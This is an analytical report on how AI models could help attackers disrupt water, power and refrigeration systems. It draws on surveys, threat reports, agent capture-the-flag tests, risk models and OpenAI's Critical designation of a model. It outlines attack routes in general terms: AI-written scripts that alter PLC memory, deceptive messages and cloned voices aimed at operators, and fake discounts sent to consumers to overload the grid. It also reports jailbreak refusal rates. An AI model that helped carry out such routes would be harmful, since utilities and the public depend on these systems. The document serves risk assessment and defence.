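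The SANS Institute asked 696 industrial practitioners how long they could run their critical processes by hand, without a central control system, and published the results in November 2026. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* reports that 15% said they could sustain safe production this way for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

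The fully capable share could be anywhere from 15% to 55%, depending on how many of those who didn't know are in fact fully capable. This uncertainty is itself a problem, because staff at a plant that has never tried to run by hand for two days may discover during an attack that they need more people than they have.

Security chiefs were far more confident. None expected their plants to stop if attackers had compromised all their office IT. Of these respondents, 38% expected to keep running indefinitely with the control systems cut off from other networks, and the other 62% expected to manage temporarily by hand. Their sample was smaller than the main one, and SANS advises caution with these figures.

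The two groups also answered different questions. The security chiefs were asked about a failure of the office network, which the control system might survive, while the practitioners were asked about losing the central controls. A plant that can run "temporarily" by hand may still be unable to do so for 48 hours. Both answers can therefore be right, but the security chiefs' confidence would be more persuasive if more of them had tested it. Only 14% reported routine technical tests, and 43% described theirs as ad hoc or missing major elements.

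Exercises often leave out the people who would have to do the work. Security chiefs said their discussion-based exercises for industrial incidents required the IT security team in 83% of cases, but plant managers, engineers and operators in only 58%. In the survey's 2023 edition, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident, according to the SANS Institute. That doesn't mean the ability to work by hand has declined since, because a plan covering only a few hours would have counted in 2023.

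The 48-hour limit matters more at some plants than at others. A small waterworks with one well may need only one person to switch the pump on and off. A refinery has thousands of readings and valves, and may be impossible to run safely by hand for long. A power company that can operate its breakers manually still has to send crews to each substation, so it can cope better with an attack on one substation than with simultaneous attacks on thirty.

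### How long recovery takes

An interruption begins when staff can no longer run a plant by hand and have not yet restored its controls. If they can keep a waterworks going for two days but need five to rebuild its controls, the town goes three days without normal supply, less whatever time its tanks can cover. Restoring the controls a day sooner therefore shortens the interruption as much as running the plant by hand for another day.

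In the 2026 survey, 27% of respondents said they could bring their most critical facility back within a day. The figure was 46% among those who tested their plans at least once a year and had fully included industrial systems in their wider recovery plans. Help Net Security points out that both figures are the respondents' own estimates. Well-prepared organisations may also have more money and better equipment, so the difference doesn't prove that testing speeds recovery.

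Reports of actual incidents are more reliable than such estimates. In SANS's 2025 survey, nearly 40% of incidents disrupted operations, and almost 20% of facilities took more than a month to recover fully. A facility can resume service long before it has checked every computer, so a month's recovery doesn't mean a month without water or power. SANS sells training in incident response and uses these figures to recommend regular exercises.

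The smaller Polish heat plant reloaded its controllers after a short stoppage because its operators had saved copies of the programs, and a model that finds a weakness faster doesn't make such a repair slower. Leo Simonovich, who heads the security business at Siemens Energy, a seller of industrial equipment, argued in an opinion piece for POWER that AI can exploit a weakness within minutes, while operators take months to discover and recover from an incident. That comparison fits some intrusions but is misleading as a description of physical harm.

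Recovery also depends on particular people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe operational risk. These employees may be the only ones who know how an old controller works or which valve to turn first. Replacing the old equipment isn't always realistic. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that some systems have run for decades and that operators can't even isolate all of them from other networks without disrupting their work.

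## Harm done through people who have the access

Staff who know how to run a plant by hand can also stop it, so an attacker could cause a physical effect by deceiving them with text alone. For example, a false e-mail might persuade an operator to turn off a town's pump. The attacker would not need to get past a firewall or guess a password, because the operator already has access.

A model's text can also cause harm when people act on it. An attacker can run a program the model wrote, and members of the public who believe a false message can change how much water, fuel or electricity they use. An agent with limited tool access could do much of this work, because the model only has to read and write.

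### What CyberAv3ngers asked ChatGPT

In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that appeared to belong to CyberAv3ngers, the Iranian-affiliated group behind the Aliquippa attack. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) reports that the users asked for the default passwords of industrial equipment, and for the names of electricity companies, contractors and common controllers in Jordan. They wanted help with scripts that searched for vulnerable systems and with a program that could exchange Modbus messages. They also asked how to disguise malicious code and how to get passwords out of a computer after breaking into it.

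OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group only "limited, incremental capabilities" that it could have got from public, non-AI tools. The company had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the group's requests support it, since anyone can look up a default password in a manual. OpenAI could not see what the group did with the answers.

The group's earlier attacks also suggest that it did not depend on a model. OpenAI mentions a December 2023 attack that disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. The disruption was local, and nobody has reported that AI played a part in the attack.

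OpenAI found the accounts through a tip-off, according to its report *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the longer report that first included this case. Without the tip, the company might have taken longer to notice the group, because an engineer or a security tester might ask many of the same questions.

Hackers have made more use of AI since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a shift from early trials to "industrial-scale" use. In July the security company Recorded Future (2026) judged that AI had very likely sped up what Iran could already do in hacking and several other fields rather than created new capabilities. Both findings can be right, because a group can use models every day for work it already knew how to do.

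### The August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write programs aimed at Siemens controllers (NSA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed or poorly protected controllers. They then had AI write scripts from public information and a free software library, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program. The targeted models include some safety controllers.

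The agencies think the attackers were studying plants and practising on particular controllers to prepare for later disruption. They report that the attackers read and wrote data on controllers, but they don't describe any pump, valve or breaker moving as a result. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing.

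The agencies did not identify the attackers either (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* says a link to that summer's attacks on American water systems is likely, but the agencies did not make one. They had named Iranian-affiliated hackers in a separate warning, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), last updated in July. The two warnings concern similar targets, but many groups look for exposed controllers.

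The agencies' strongest claim about AI is that it "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. They give no measurement of this and don't explain how they know AI wrote the scripts, though they may have evidence they can't publish. Siemens said the warning involved no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie. The free library already handled the controllers' protocol, so a competent programmer could have written similar scripts without AI. AI would be much more help to someone who can't program.

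An agent with limited tools could have written these scripts, but a person would have had to run them on a computer that could reach the controllers. Owners can therefore stop such an attack by taking the controllers off the internet, whether a person or a model wrote the scripts. The agencies add that owners may not know their controllers are exposed if a contractor set up the remote access.

### AI on the group's own servers

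In November 2026 Recorded Future published evidence that CyberAv3ngers had begun to install AI tools on its own servers. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) summarises the findings. In October Recorded Future had found the settings for a program that lets users switch between several companies' models, as well as chat software set up for Persian speakers. Its researchers thought that people linked to the group probably used these servers. Other servers in the network that the group uses to hide its traffic had exchanged data with servers that host Claude.

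*Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reported in December that Recorded Future believed the group or an affiliate was probably behind the two waves of attacks on refrigeration in Europe, but had not independently linked the group's servers to them. The table separates the evidence from the inferences.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The group asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment in 2024 | OpenAI published the requests; a source it trusts identified the group |
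| The group had AI software on its servers in 2026 | Researchers found the software; they infer that the group used the servers |
| The group used Claude in its attacks | Researchers saw traffic between servers but confirmed no misuse |
| AI helped with the refrigeration attacks | Not established; an Israeli incident responder thinks it helped the hackers understand the equipment |
| The group is preparing another attack | Not established; researchers found servers ready for use but no new targets |

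If a provider closes the group's account, a program that switches between models lets the group switch to another provider's model without changing the rest of its tools. But the group could also use the program to translate documents or write propaganda, so finding it on a server does not show that anyone used it against a controller.

The number of attacks in 2026 doesn't measure how much AI helped. Sean Tufts, a technology executive at the industrial security company Claroty, told Sabin that geopolitics had increased industrial hacking more than AI had. Iran was at war with the United States, and he thought Iranian hackers had stopped holding back. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another security company, had seen more probing of exposed equipment but found it hard to tell how much AI was doing.

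The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) reports that Iran-linked hackers have gone from targeting one manufacturer's equipment to targeting equipment from several. A group might expand this way because it uses AI to learn about unfamiliar equipment, or because it has more people or more urgent orders.

### RAND's tests with chatbots and agents

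Reports of real attacks can't show what the attackers would have achieved without AI. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, tested this more directly by giving novices and people with technical backgrounds eight hours to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Participants could use the leading chatbots of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from using them, and participants in both groups almost never solved the harder challenges.

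In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs on its user's computer. They used it with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

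The title refers to novices, but the researchers ran the agent themselves. It is reasonable to infer that a novice could do the same, since the instructions were so simple. A real novice might still fail to install the program or fail to notice that it had stopped working. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation deters some people, but they expect this to matter less over time because a chatbot can explain the steps.

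The study can't show how much of the agent's improvement over the chatbots came from being able to run code, because the agent also used newer models and no participant had to understand and carry out its advice. Chatbots are the closer match to an agent with limited tools, because they produce text and leave a person to do the rest. The chatbots of 2025 gave that person no measurable help, but the test may have missed a small uplift, and a chatbot from late 2026 might help more.

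The challenges had no defenders, and success meant finding a piece of text, which is very different from changing how a pump runs. In one case, a model used what another model had already done to the target, which saved it time and money. Something similar could happen at a utility that only partly repairs a compromised system, because the next intruder would have less work to do.

Other agents that can run code are available to anyone. On 21 October 2026, Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running ARTEX, an open-source agent that carries out break-ins largely on its own. By 19 November there were 2,978, IntelFusions reports. Recorded Future did not count these as confirmed attacks, and security staff can use such a tool to test their own networks. But the limits on an agent's tools depend on who runs it, and someone who finds a browser-only agent too weak can install one that opens network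 connections.

### Six months of research in 28 minutes

Attacking a refrigerator's controller takes some knowledge of refrigeration equipment as well as general hacking skill. Tufts told Sabin that Claroty had used AI to reproduce six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. If six months means about 1,000 working hours, the AI was roughly 2,000 times faster.

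That figure probably overstates how much time an attacker would save, because Claroty repeated research whose results it already knew. The original researchers must have tried some ideas that failed, whereas someone repeating the work can steer the model towards the answer and recognise it. If Claroty had published any of the results, the model might also have learned them in training or found them online. Tufts did not explain how much time people spent preparing the task and checking the output. Claroty sells protection for industrial systems, and nobody has independently confirmed the claim.

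Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show that the French attackers needed AI, because France's cybersecurity agency blamed the break-ins on basic failings such as weak passwords. A model could have helped more with the next step, working out which settings would heat a refrigerator.

AI models could interest attackers in rare equipment they used to ignore, by making it faster and cheaper to study. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint, who gives the example of a system with only twelve copies worldwide. Few attackers would spend months studying it, but they might study it if that took "$3 and three minutes" with a model. Wieczorek adds that defenders, who also could not justify the effort before, can use AI to write protections for such equipment.

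Studying a product still differs from studying a plant. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who used to work at CISA, told Alspach that AI mainly lets attackers carry out more ordinary attacks more quickly. In August, Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial research team of a Russian antivirus company, still saw a gap between today's mass attackers and the specialists who once attacked physical processes. It expected AI to close this gap soon, partly because industrial companies are giving models more and more of their technical work.

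### Attackers who already work at the plant

An insider may already have the access and process knowledge that other attackers lack. In 2000, Vitek Boden released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers in Maroochy Shire, Australia. He had worked for the company that installed the district's radio-controlled sewage equipment, so he knew how to send it commands and what they would do. A model would have added little to his abilities.

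A model could be more help to an employee who has access but doesn't understand the process. For example, an office manager with a login to the control screen could ask a model what each setting does and which changes staff would be slow to notice. The employee would provide the login and live readings that a browser-only agent lacks. Text alone may help such employees most, but none of the studies above tested them.

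### Deceiving the staff

An attacker can deceive employees who wouldn't knowingly help. The attacker may use a false message to get a password or deliver malware, as the e-mails in Ukraine did in 2015, and then needs people or software to use the access. The attacker may instead use the message to get an operator to change something at the plant, which doesn't require an intruder to enter the network.

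Models make such messages easier to write. According to SecurityBrief US, Recorded Future's July report found that models help Iranian operators produce convincing false messages in foreign languages and adapt them to current events. Utility staff can therefore no longer rely on clumsy language to reveal a foreign attacker.

Security filters can still block a well-written message. In 2024 SweetSpecter, a group that OpenAI suspects is based in China, sent malware to some OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Accounts linked to the group had asked ChatGPT what topics would interest government employees and how to name attachments so that filters would let them through. OpenAI's filters blocked the e-mails before they reached employees' work inboxes. OpenAI does not claim that its model wrote these e-mails. A message that only asks somebody to act contains no malware,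 so a filter has less to detect.

Attackers can also imitate a person's voice. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial systems, one in five respondents had come across attempts to deceive site staff with deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. Plants are vulnerable to this, according to Help Net Security, because staff often approve equipment changes or after-hours remote access by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice. Voice-cloning software now needs a shorter recording of the person than it used to.

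The survey's figure of one in five plants counts attempts by false callers that respondents noticed, whether or not the attempts succeeded. Respondents who believed the caller may never have found out that the call was fake, and others may have mistaken an ordinary fraudster for a cloned voice. The published account does not mention anyone operating a pump or valve because of such a call. An agent limited to text can't make the call itself, but it could write the caller's script.

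Operators' knowledge also limits what a deceiver can achieve. An operator at a waterworks would refuse to raise a chemical dose a hundredfold, whoever asked. The deceiver has to request something that sounds normal but still does harm, which again requires knowledge of the plant. Asking the operator to stop a pump for maintenance is more believable, but the operator will see the tank's level fall and can restart the pump. Such a request would most likely cause a nuisance or a local interruption.

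A false warning about intruders in the network could do more harm at a company that might shut down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021. The intrusion at Colonial was real, however, and managers would look for signs of one before stopping a major fuel supply. None of the attacks described earlier began with a false warning.

Simple checks work against all of these messages. Staff can call back on a number the utility already has, and a second person can approve any change that affects safety. Neither check requires anyone to recognise a cloned voice. Most maintenance requests can wait the few minutes these checks take, but a caller who claims there is an emergency may persuade staff to skip them.

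### Misleading the public

Electricity customers together control part of the grid's demand, though each controls very little. In a 2020 article in the journal *PLOS ONE*, Gururaghav Raman and his co-authors examined whether an attacker could use false messages to manipulate that demand. In their scenario, the attacker sends people in Greater London notices of a fake discount so that they use more electricity when demand is already highest. The researchers surveyed people about whether they would follow such a message and forward it to friends, and used the answers to model how it would spread. In their simulations, the extra demand could black out parts of the city if the grid was already heavily loaded.

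There are several reasons to doubt that the message would cause a blackout. People who say in a survey that they would move their laundry to the evening may not do it, and forwarding a message takes less effort than acting on it. Many customers pay the same price at every hour and might wonder how the discount would work. The energy company could deny the offer as soon as customers began asking about it. Even if many people believed the message, reserves and load shedding would have to fail, or be too small, before the whole city lost power.

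The attacker would also need a very large audience. Continental Europe's reserves have long covered a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. Suppose each household that acts on the message switches on an appliance that uses 2 kilowatts. To add 3,000 megawatts of demand, 1.5 million households would have to act at about the same time. If one household in twenty that sees the message acts on it, 30 million would have to see it. Electric cars make the attack easier. A home charger may draw 7 kilowatts, so about 430,000 cars would be enough.

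British grid operators have handled a surge of about this size. When England lost a World Cup semi-final on penalties in 1990, viewers switched on their kettles, and demand rose by around 2,800 megawatts without a blackout. The operators knew when the match would end, though, and could have power stations ready. They would have no warning of a false discount unless they saw the message too. An overload of one neighbourhood's wires is more plausible than a citywide blackout, because far fewer cars and appliances could cause it.

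A model can write these messages easily, but it can't make people read them. OpenAI reported in 2024 that most of the election posts it had traced to its models got few or no likes, shares or comments. It put all the election campaigns in the second-lowest of six categories for reach. The deception that reached the most people on social media, among the cases OpenAI described, was a hoax about the use of AI. These results are two years old and concern politics, so a message that promises cheaper electricity might do better.

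Fuel supplies may be more vulnerable than electricity supplies to a false message. A grid has automatic reserves for a sudden rise in demand, but a filling station has only the fuel in its tanks until the next delivery. In September 2021 British motorists emptied many filling stations within days of news that a few had closed for lack of delivery drivers, even though refineries still had fuel. That news was true, but motorists who believed a false report would behave the same way.

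### What level of harm each route could reach

The table gives a judgement of the highest level that each route could plausibly reach, using the five levels defined at the start.

| Route | What people have to do | Highest plausible level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a beginner | Find exposed equipment and run the program | Local interruption, sometimes equipment damage | Agents solve hacking exercises; uplift against real plants unmeasured |
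| Helping an experienced team | Get into the control network and understand the process | Regional outage | Such teams have caused one without AI; no case shows that AI raised the level |
| Deceiving staff | Believe the message and skip the checks | Local interruption; a regional outage if a large operator shuts down | Survey reports of attempts, without outcomes |
| Misleading the public | Act in large numbers at about the same time | Local interruption for electricity; regional outage for fuel | A simulation for electricity; panic buying after true news for fuel |

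A high level of harm in the table does not mean that the model contributes much to it. An experienced team can cause a regional outage largely with what it already has, and a model might only save it a few weeks of preparation. A beginner might stop a single well with a model's help but might have done nothing without it. The model is responsible for more of the harm in the beginner's attack, even though that attack is at a lower level.

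None of these routes comes close to causing a catastrophe. To keep a large region without water or power for weeks, an attacker would have to prevent staff from restoring service, for example by destroying equipment that takes months to replace. A false message can delay staff, but they will eventually check the tank or breaker themselves.

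## Estimating the size of the harm

The worst outcome an attack could have is a poor measure of the harm to expect from it, because most attempts fail before they reach a pump or a breaker. Expected harm is the average over many attempts, including the failures. It can be calculated from the four steps that every attack has to complete:

> expected harm per attempt = chance of reaching the target × chance of access once there × chance of a physical effect given access × chance of damage given that effect × size of the damage

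Each step's chance of success applies only to attempts that got past the step before it. Multiplying the four chances gives the chance of completing the whole attack, so an attacker who gets past each step half the time completes all four in about 6% of attempts.

### Three cases with invented numbers

All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves. In the first case, a model with only a browser tries to cut off the water in one particular town. In the second, an agent starts inside the control network of a similar waterworks. In the third, a skilled team uses a model to help attack a regional power company.

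| | Browser-only model | Agent inside a control network | Skilled team with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reach | 2% | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of access | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of a physical effect | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of damage | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of all four | 0.02% | 3% | 5% |
| Size of the damage | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Expected harm per attempt | $20 | $3,000 | $2.5 million |

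In the first case, the expected harm depends most on whether the model can reach a town's control screen. The average is $20 per attempt because one attempt in 5,000 costs the town $100,000. If every town had its control screen on the public internet, the expected harm would rise fiftyfold, to $1,000. A model that never failed to produce a physical effect would only double the expected harm.

In the second case the agent already has reach, so the expected harm depends most on the chance that a change does damage before it is reversed. Staff and automatic protection reverse nine in ten changes before they do any harm. If none were reversed, the expected harm would rise tenfold, to $30,000. If nine in ten were still reversed, an agent that was perfect at both access and physical effects would raise it only to $10,000.

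In the third case, the team is not much more likely to succeed than the agent in the control network, but its expected harm is more than 800 times as high, mostly because a regional outage does far more damage than a town losing its water.

The model is responsible for only part of the $2.5 million in expected harm from the team. If the team would have had a 40% chance of reach without it, the expected harm would have been $2 million, so the model added $500,000. That is 25,000 times the browser-only model's $20. But the browser-only model is cheap to run, and an attacker could use it on many towns. At $20 of expected harm each, 100,000 attempts would cause as much as one attempt by the team without a model.

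### What a laboratory success rate can measure

A laboratory test completes some steps for the model and ends before others, so its success rate can't be used as the success rate for the whole chain. In *PLCBench*, agents started with a connection to the controller and reached their goal in 31% of runs. They got the controller to accept a value in 59% of runs, and reached the goal in 53% of those. The 59% could inform the estimate for access, and the 53% the estimate for a physical effect. Neither helps estimate the chance of reach or damage. Using the 31% as the browser-only model's chance of doing damage would overstate that chance by a factor of about 1,500.

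The UK institute's tests on simulated networks start with the intruder already in the office network and mostly measure how far the intruder can get from there. None of these tests measures how often a physical effect leads to damage at a working plant.

Combining figures from different sources can also mislead, because the formula requires the chance of access at plants the attacker can reach. An owner who leaves a control screen on the public internet may be more likely to keep the factory password. An average over all plants would then understate the chance of access at the exposed ones.

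### Repeated attempts and shared weaknesses

Repeated attacks on the same town help only with things that vary from one attempt to the next, such as whether the agent misreads a page. They don't change whether the town's control screen is on the internet. In the example, 98% of towns have no screen online, so even unlimited attempts on one town have at most a 2% chance of success. If the browser-only model made 5,000 attempts, treating each as an independent 0.02% chance would wrongly put the probability of at least one success at 63%. Repeated attempts also give staff more chances to notice the attack.

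The range of possible harm from an attack on many towns depends on whether their risks are independent. Suppose 1,000 towns each have a 1% chance of losing their water. If those chances are independent, about ten towns will lose it, and more than 25 almost never will. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same product, and there is a 1% chance that the attacker finds a weakness that works on every copy. Usually no town will lose its water, but there is a 1% chance that all of them will.

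The average is ten towns either way, but the expected harm is equal only if 1,000 simultaneous failures do exactly 1,000 times as much harm as one. They probably do more, because neighbouring towns can't supply each other with water. The attack on French refrigerators, which hit about 700 sites in one night, looks more like the simultaneous pattern. An estimate that treats each site separately would barely reflect the risk of such a night.

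### SaferAI's risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to whole categories of attack. It multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success, which gives an expected loss in dollars per year.

The nine models cover attacks ranging from e-mail fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Two concern American electricity companies. In the smaller scenario, a company with about 500,000 customers suffers outages that last from hours to days. In the larger one, attackers disconnect about 30 substations of a company with seven to nine million customers, and around a million lose power. Both scenarios assume attackers at the fourth of five skill levels, that of leading state-level hacking organisations.

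The researchers left out attacks on infrastructure by amateurs because they considered them generally unrealistic. That is reasonable for a large power company, but less so for a small waterworks with an open control screen. Their method would also work poorly in such a case, because it estimates how much AI multiplies an existing risk, and there is no risk to multiply if nobody at a given skill level attacks that kind of target today.

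To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The steps include getting into the network, moving through it and causing the final effect. As in the formula above, each step's chance of success assumes that the previous step succeeded. The researchers made estimates for attackers without useful AI, with the best models of October 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

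Nobody has measured how a benchmark score changes the outcome of real attacks, so Murray and colleagues asked experts for estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. Nine of the 43 security experts invited took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other eight scenarios, including the two involving power companies, while playing five different experts. One human expert then looked for implausible values.

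The estimated risk rose with the AI of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, including both on power companies, and was significantly higher still with the hypothetical model. For the larger power company, the simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated break-ins, but that the hypothetical model probably could. The hypothetical model increased the number of attackers who would try the large company relative to the small one, but successful attacks increased less at the large company.

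The researchers also worked out which factor contributed most to the increase. Because the factors multiply, they compared logarithms. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and raises the chance of success by a quarter, the risk becomes 2.5 times as large. The logarithm of 2 is about three times the logarithm of 1.25, so the extra attackers account for roughly three quarters of the increase. No single factor was the main cause in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

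The results for power companies depend heavily on the simulated experts. In the ransomware scenario, which human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates. The figures for power companies may therefore be too low. In two other scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates.

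Other assumptions push the estimates up. Attackers in these models have full use of the AI, with no safeguards, and defenders don't improve in response. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also warn that rare, very costly attacks can make up much of the expected harm, and that experts find it hard to judge how likely or severe these would be.

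### The *Business Blackout* scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies for the insurance market Lloyd's, estimates the cost of a hypothetical cyberattack on the power grid of the north-eastern United States.

In the Lloyd's scenario, hired programmers study the grid for months and hide malware in the control rooms of power stations. They get into more than 100 sites, but protective relays would prevent damage at 57% of them. The attackers damage 50 of the nearly 700 generators that Lloyd's estimates are in the region. The grid becomes unstable, and owners keep undamaged generators switched off until they understand what happened. The blackout affects 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC.

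The researchers calculated three versions. The loss is the reduction in US economic output over five years.

| Version | Generators damaged | Weeks until 90% of power is back | Average days without power in the region | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 | 3.8 | $243 billion |
| Slower recovery | 50 | 3 | 8.1 | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 | 13.8 | $1,024 billion |

The first two versions have the same number of damaged generators, but the slower recovery more than doubles the loss. The calculation assumes that during the outage, exports from the affected area stop, and consumption and workers' productivity there fall by half. People also die in the scenario, for example from heat in nursing homes. The scenario would be a catastrophe on the scale used here.

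The researchers describe the scenario as improbable and say it is not a prediction, but they judged it likely enough to fall within the one-in-200-year standard that insurers must be able to withstand. If the standard version happened once every 200 years, it would cost an average of about $1.2 billion a year. If it happened once every 2,000 years, it would average about $120 million a year. The expected harm therefore depends as much on this uncertain frequency as on the size of the loss.

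No attack so far confirms that the scenario, which requires wrecking 50 generators within a short time, is feasible. In the Aurora test, engineers wrecked one generator after reprogramming its protection. An agent with limited tools could help with some of the early research but would have no access to the control rooms.

### How OpenAI defines severe harm and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on which model abilities are dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The April 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The standard version of the blackout scenario would meet that threshold on economic damage alone. The French refrigerator attack spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros, which is thousands of times below the economic threshold.

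A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks for them. It is also at that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at this level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated it the first model to reach Critical.

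The company's evidence came from ordinary computing. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it found and used two more that were previously unknown.

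OpenAI reported no test of Astra on a controller, a water system or a power grid. It did not claim that Astra can cause a blackout or predict how a plant will respond to a command. The "critical systems" in the definition could include industrial ones, but the published evidence does not show that Astra can break into them.

The designation is also conditional. OpenAI wrote that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access", and repeated the phrase in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model two days later. The condition matters here because an agent with limited tool access has neither. It is missing from a press briefing statement by Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

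A model that finds unknown flaws mainly raises the chances of reach and access in the formula. If it raised both from 50% to 100% for the skilled team in the example, the team's expected harm would quadruple to $10 million. The model would add much less harm at a waterworks that still uses its factory password, because the attacker wouldn't need an unknown flaw.

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. Classifiers and account monitoring may stop some of the rest. But these results don't show how much the safeguards lower the expected harm, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and one useful answer may be enough.

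Murray and colleagues criticize such thresholds more broadly, arguing that a company that measures only what a model can do can't determine how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether that is enough. Their own risk models address this, but they don't consider the resulting estimates reliable enough for decisions. With a threshold based on ability, a company can at least test a model against it before release.

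### Does the record of attacks predict future harm?

Dragos reports that it has seen no real attack in which AI, acting on its own, broke into infrastructure and disrupted it. Its best evidence is the Monterrey case, in which Claude could not get past a password. The larger attacks later in 2026 don't contradict Dragos, since nobody has shown that AI carried them out. Real attacks also involve things that laboratory tests usually leave out, such as security staff, unfamiliar equipment and the attackers' reasons for attacking.

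One reason not to rely on this record is that it is incomplete. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers reveal little, especially about failed attempts, while victims can report only the attacks they notice and may keep even those quiet. Intruders can also wait before doing damage. The attackers who cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 had been in the companies' networks for more than six months, so an AI-assisted intrusion from late 2026 might have no visible effect until well into 2027.

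The record also contains too few cases to rule much out. Suppose investigators have studied ten intrusions in which AI could have caused a disruption, and it caused none. The true rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten intrusions would produce no disruptions about one time in twenty. With 100 intrusions and no disruptions, the upper limit would fall to about 3%. Dragos does not give the number of intrusions behind its statement, and it describes Monterrey as an early case.

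The pace of progress is the strongest reason to doubt that the past is a good guide. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the length grows almost sixfold in a year. Two later models did better than either trend predicted. The models used in Monterrey are therefore a weak guide to what an intruder could do with the models available a year later.

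AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would translate to networks with defenders. A model that can complete longer hacking tasks also doesn't necessarily understand pumps any better, and nobody has published a comparable trend for the ability to control a physical process.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Dragos' claim is about attacks it has observed, and it expects attackers to need less industrial knowledge as models get better at interpreting industrial software and protocols. AISI does not claim that models are already disrupting infrastructure. The two sides differ mainly in which evidence they emphasise, and each kind of evidence is suited to estimating different parts of the formula.

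Past attacks and accidents are a better guide than tests of models to how likely damage is once an attacker gets in, and how large it would be. A new model doesn't change how much water a tank holds or how long it takes to replace a transformer. But within months, new models can change the number of attempts and the chance that an attacker gets in, so tests of current models are more informative about those than intrusions from a year ago. The tests would be more convincing if their networks had defenders, which AISI plans to add.
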